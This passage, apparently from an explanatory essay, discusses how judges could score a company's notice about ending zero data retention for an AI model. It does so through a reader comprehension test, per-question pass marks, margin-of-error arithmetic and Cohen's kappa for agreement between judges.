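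They might also disagree about choice. Forrester wrote that there was no opt-out, whereas the table above lists the choice as real. Both are accurate, because customers could not use Fable 5 without retention but could decline the model and keep everything they had the day before. The criterion needs a definition, such as "people who refuse lose nothing they already had". Under that definition, the score should change if Anthropic retires its older models, because customers who stayed with them to keep ZDR would have nothing to fall back on.

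Some disagreements are about facts. For example, judges can't tell from the text whether Anthropic uses the retained prompts to look for distillation. They can ask the company or an auditor, and they should leave the score at "partly met" until someone answers.

The most interesting disagreements are about what readers will understand. One judge may think an administrator will clearly understand from "requiring limited data retention" that zero data retention (ZDR) is over, while another thinks the phrase sounds like a restriction on Anthropic. Arguing can't settle how other people will read the phrase, but the judges can test it on some readers.

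A suitable test would recruit people who manage software or security for a business, since they are the audience for this notice. They should not have followed the case. One group reads the June notice and another reads the rewritten version, in both cases for as long as they like. A third group reads nothing, so that the judges can see how much people get right by guessing. The guesses matter because people may guess in the company's favour, as they did in the fitness app experiment. Everyone then answers the same multiple-choice questions, each with an "I can't tell" option:

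1. If you start using Claude Fable 5, will Anthropic store more of your data than before, less, or the same amount?
2. Can you use Fable 5 and keep zero data retention?
3. How long will Anthropic keep a conversation that nobody flags?
4. Who might read a conversation that software does flag?
5. What can you do if you don't want Anthropic to store your data?

The judges have to write down the pass mark before anyone sees the answers. If they wait, the judge who likes the notice will be tempted to call 65 per cent good enough. They could require that at least 80 per cent of readers answer each question correctly. It is better to apply the mark to each question than to the average, because a notice could average 85 per cent while most readers got the second question wrong.

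A result close to the pass mark might be luck. If a share *p* of *n* readers answer correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 readers and *p* at 0.8, that is about 5.5 percentage points. The judges could agree that a notice clearly passes a question if at least 172 of the 200 answer it correctly (86 per cent) and clearly fails if 148 or fewer do (74 per cent). If the result falls in between, they would recruit another 200 readers. Administrators are harder to recruit than consumers, and with only 50 of them the margin would double to about 11 points. A test that small can identify a very bad notice but can't separate an adequate one from a good one.

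The figure of 80 per cent is a judgment. It means a notice could pass even if 200 of the 1,000 organisations reading it misunderstood a key point. That might be tolerable for a change in how long a company keeps login records. For a rule that lets strangers read medical conversations, the judges should set the mark higher, and the company should expect to follow up with customers individually. For a consumer notice, 80 per cent may be out of reach, since people scored about half marks with the best design in the fitness app experiment. A company that can't reach the mark with consumers should look for a way to change less, or to ask them before making the change.

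Comprehension testing can show whether a notice meets the first and second criteria and parts of the third, fourth and seventh, but not whether it is complete. Readers of Twitter's security prompts could have passed any test on the prompts' contents, because the company had left out the advertising use and testers wouldn't have known to ask about it. The judges still have to compare the notice with what the company does.

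Measuring how far the judges agree also helps. Suppose two people score the June notice separately, and each gives three "met", four "partly met" and three "not met", though not always to the same criteria. If they agree on seven of the ten, their agreement is 0.70, but with those totals they would reach about 0.34 (0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3²) by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between judges, corrects for this and comes to (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.55. Researchers often want at least 0.6, and many want 0.8. Ten scores are too few for a reliable kappa, so the judges should practise on several notices from different companies and rewrite any criterion on which they keep disagreeing.

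Anthropic, or any company about to publish such a notice, could run the comprehension test itself for a small fraction of what a customer revolt costs. It should publish the questions, the pass mark, the date it set the mark, and the results. Someone outside the company can then put the same questions to a new group of readers and check whether the results match.
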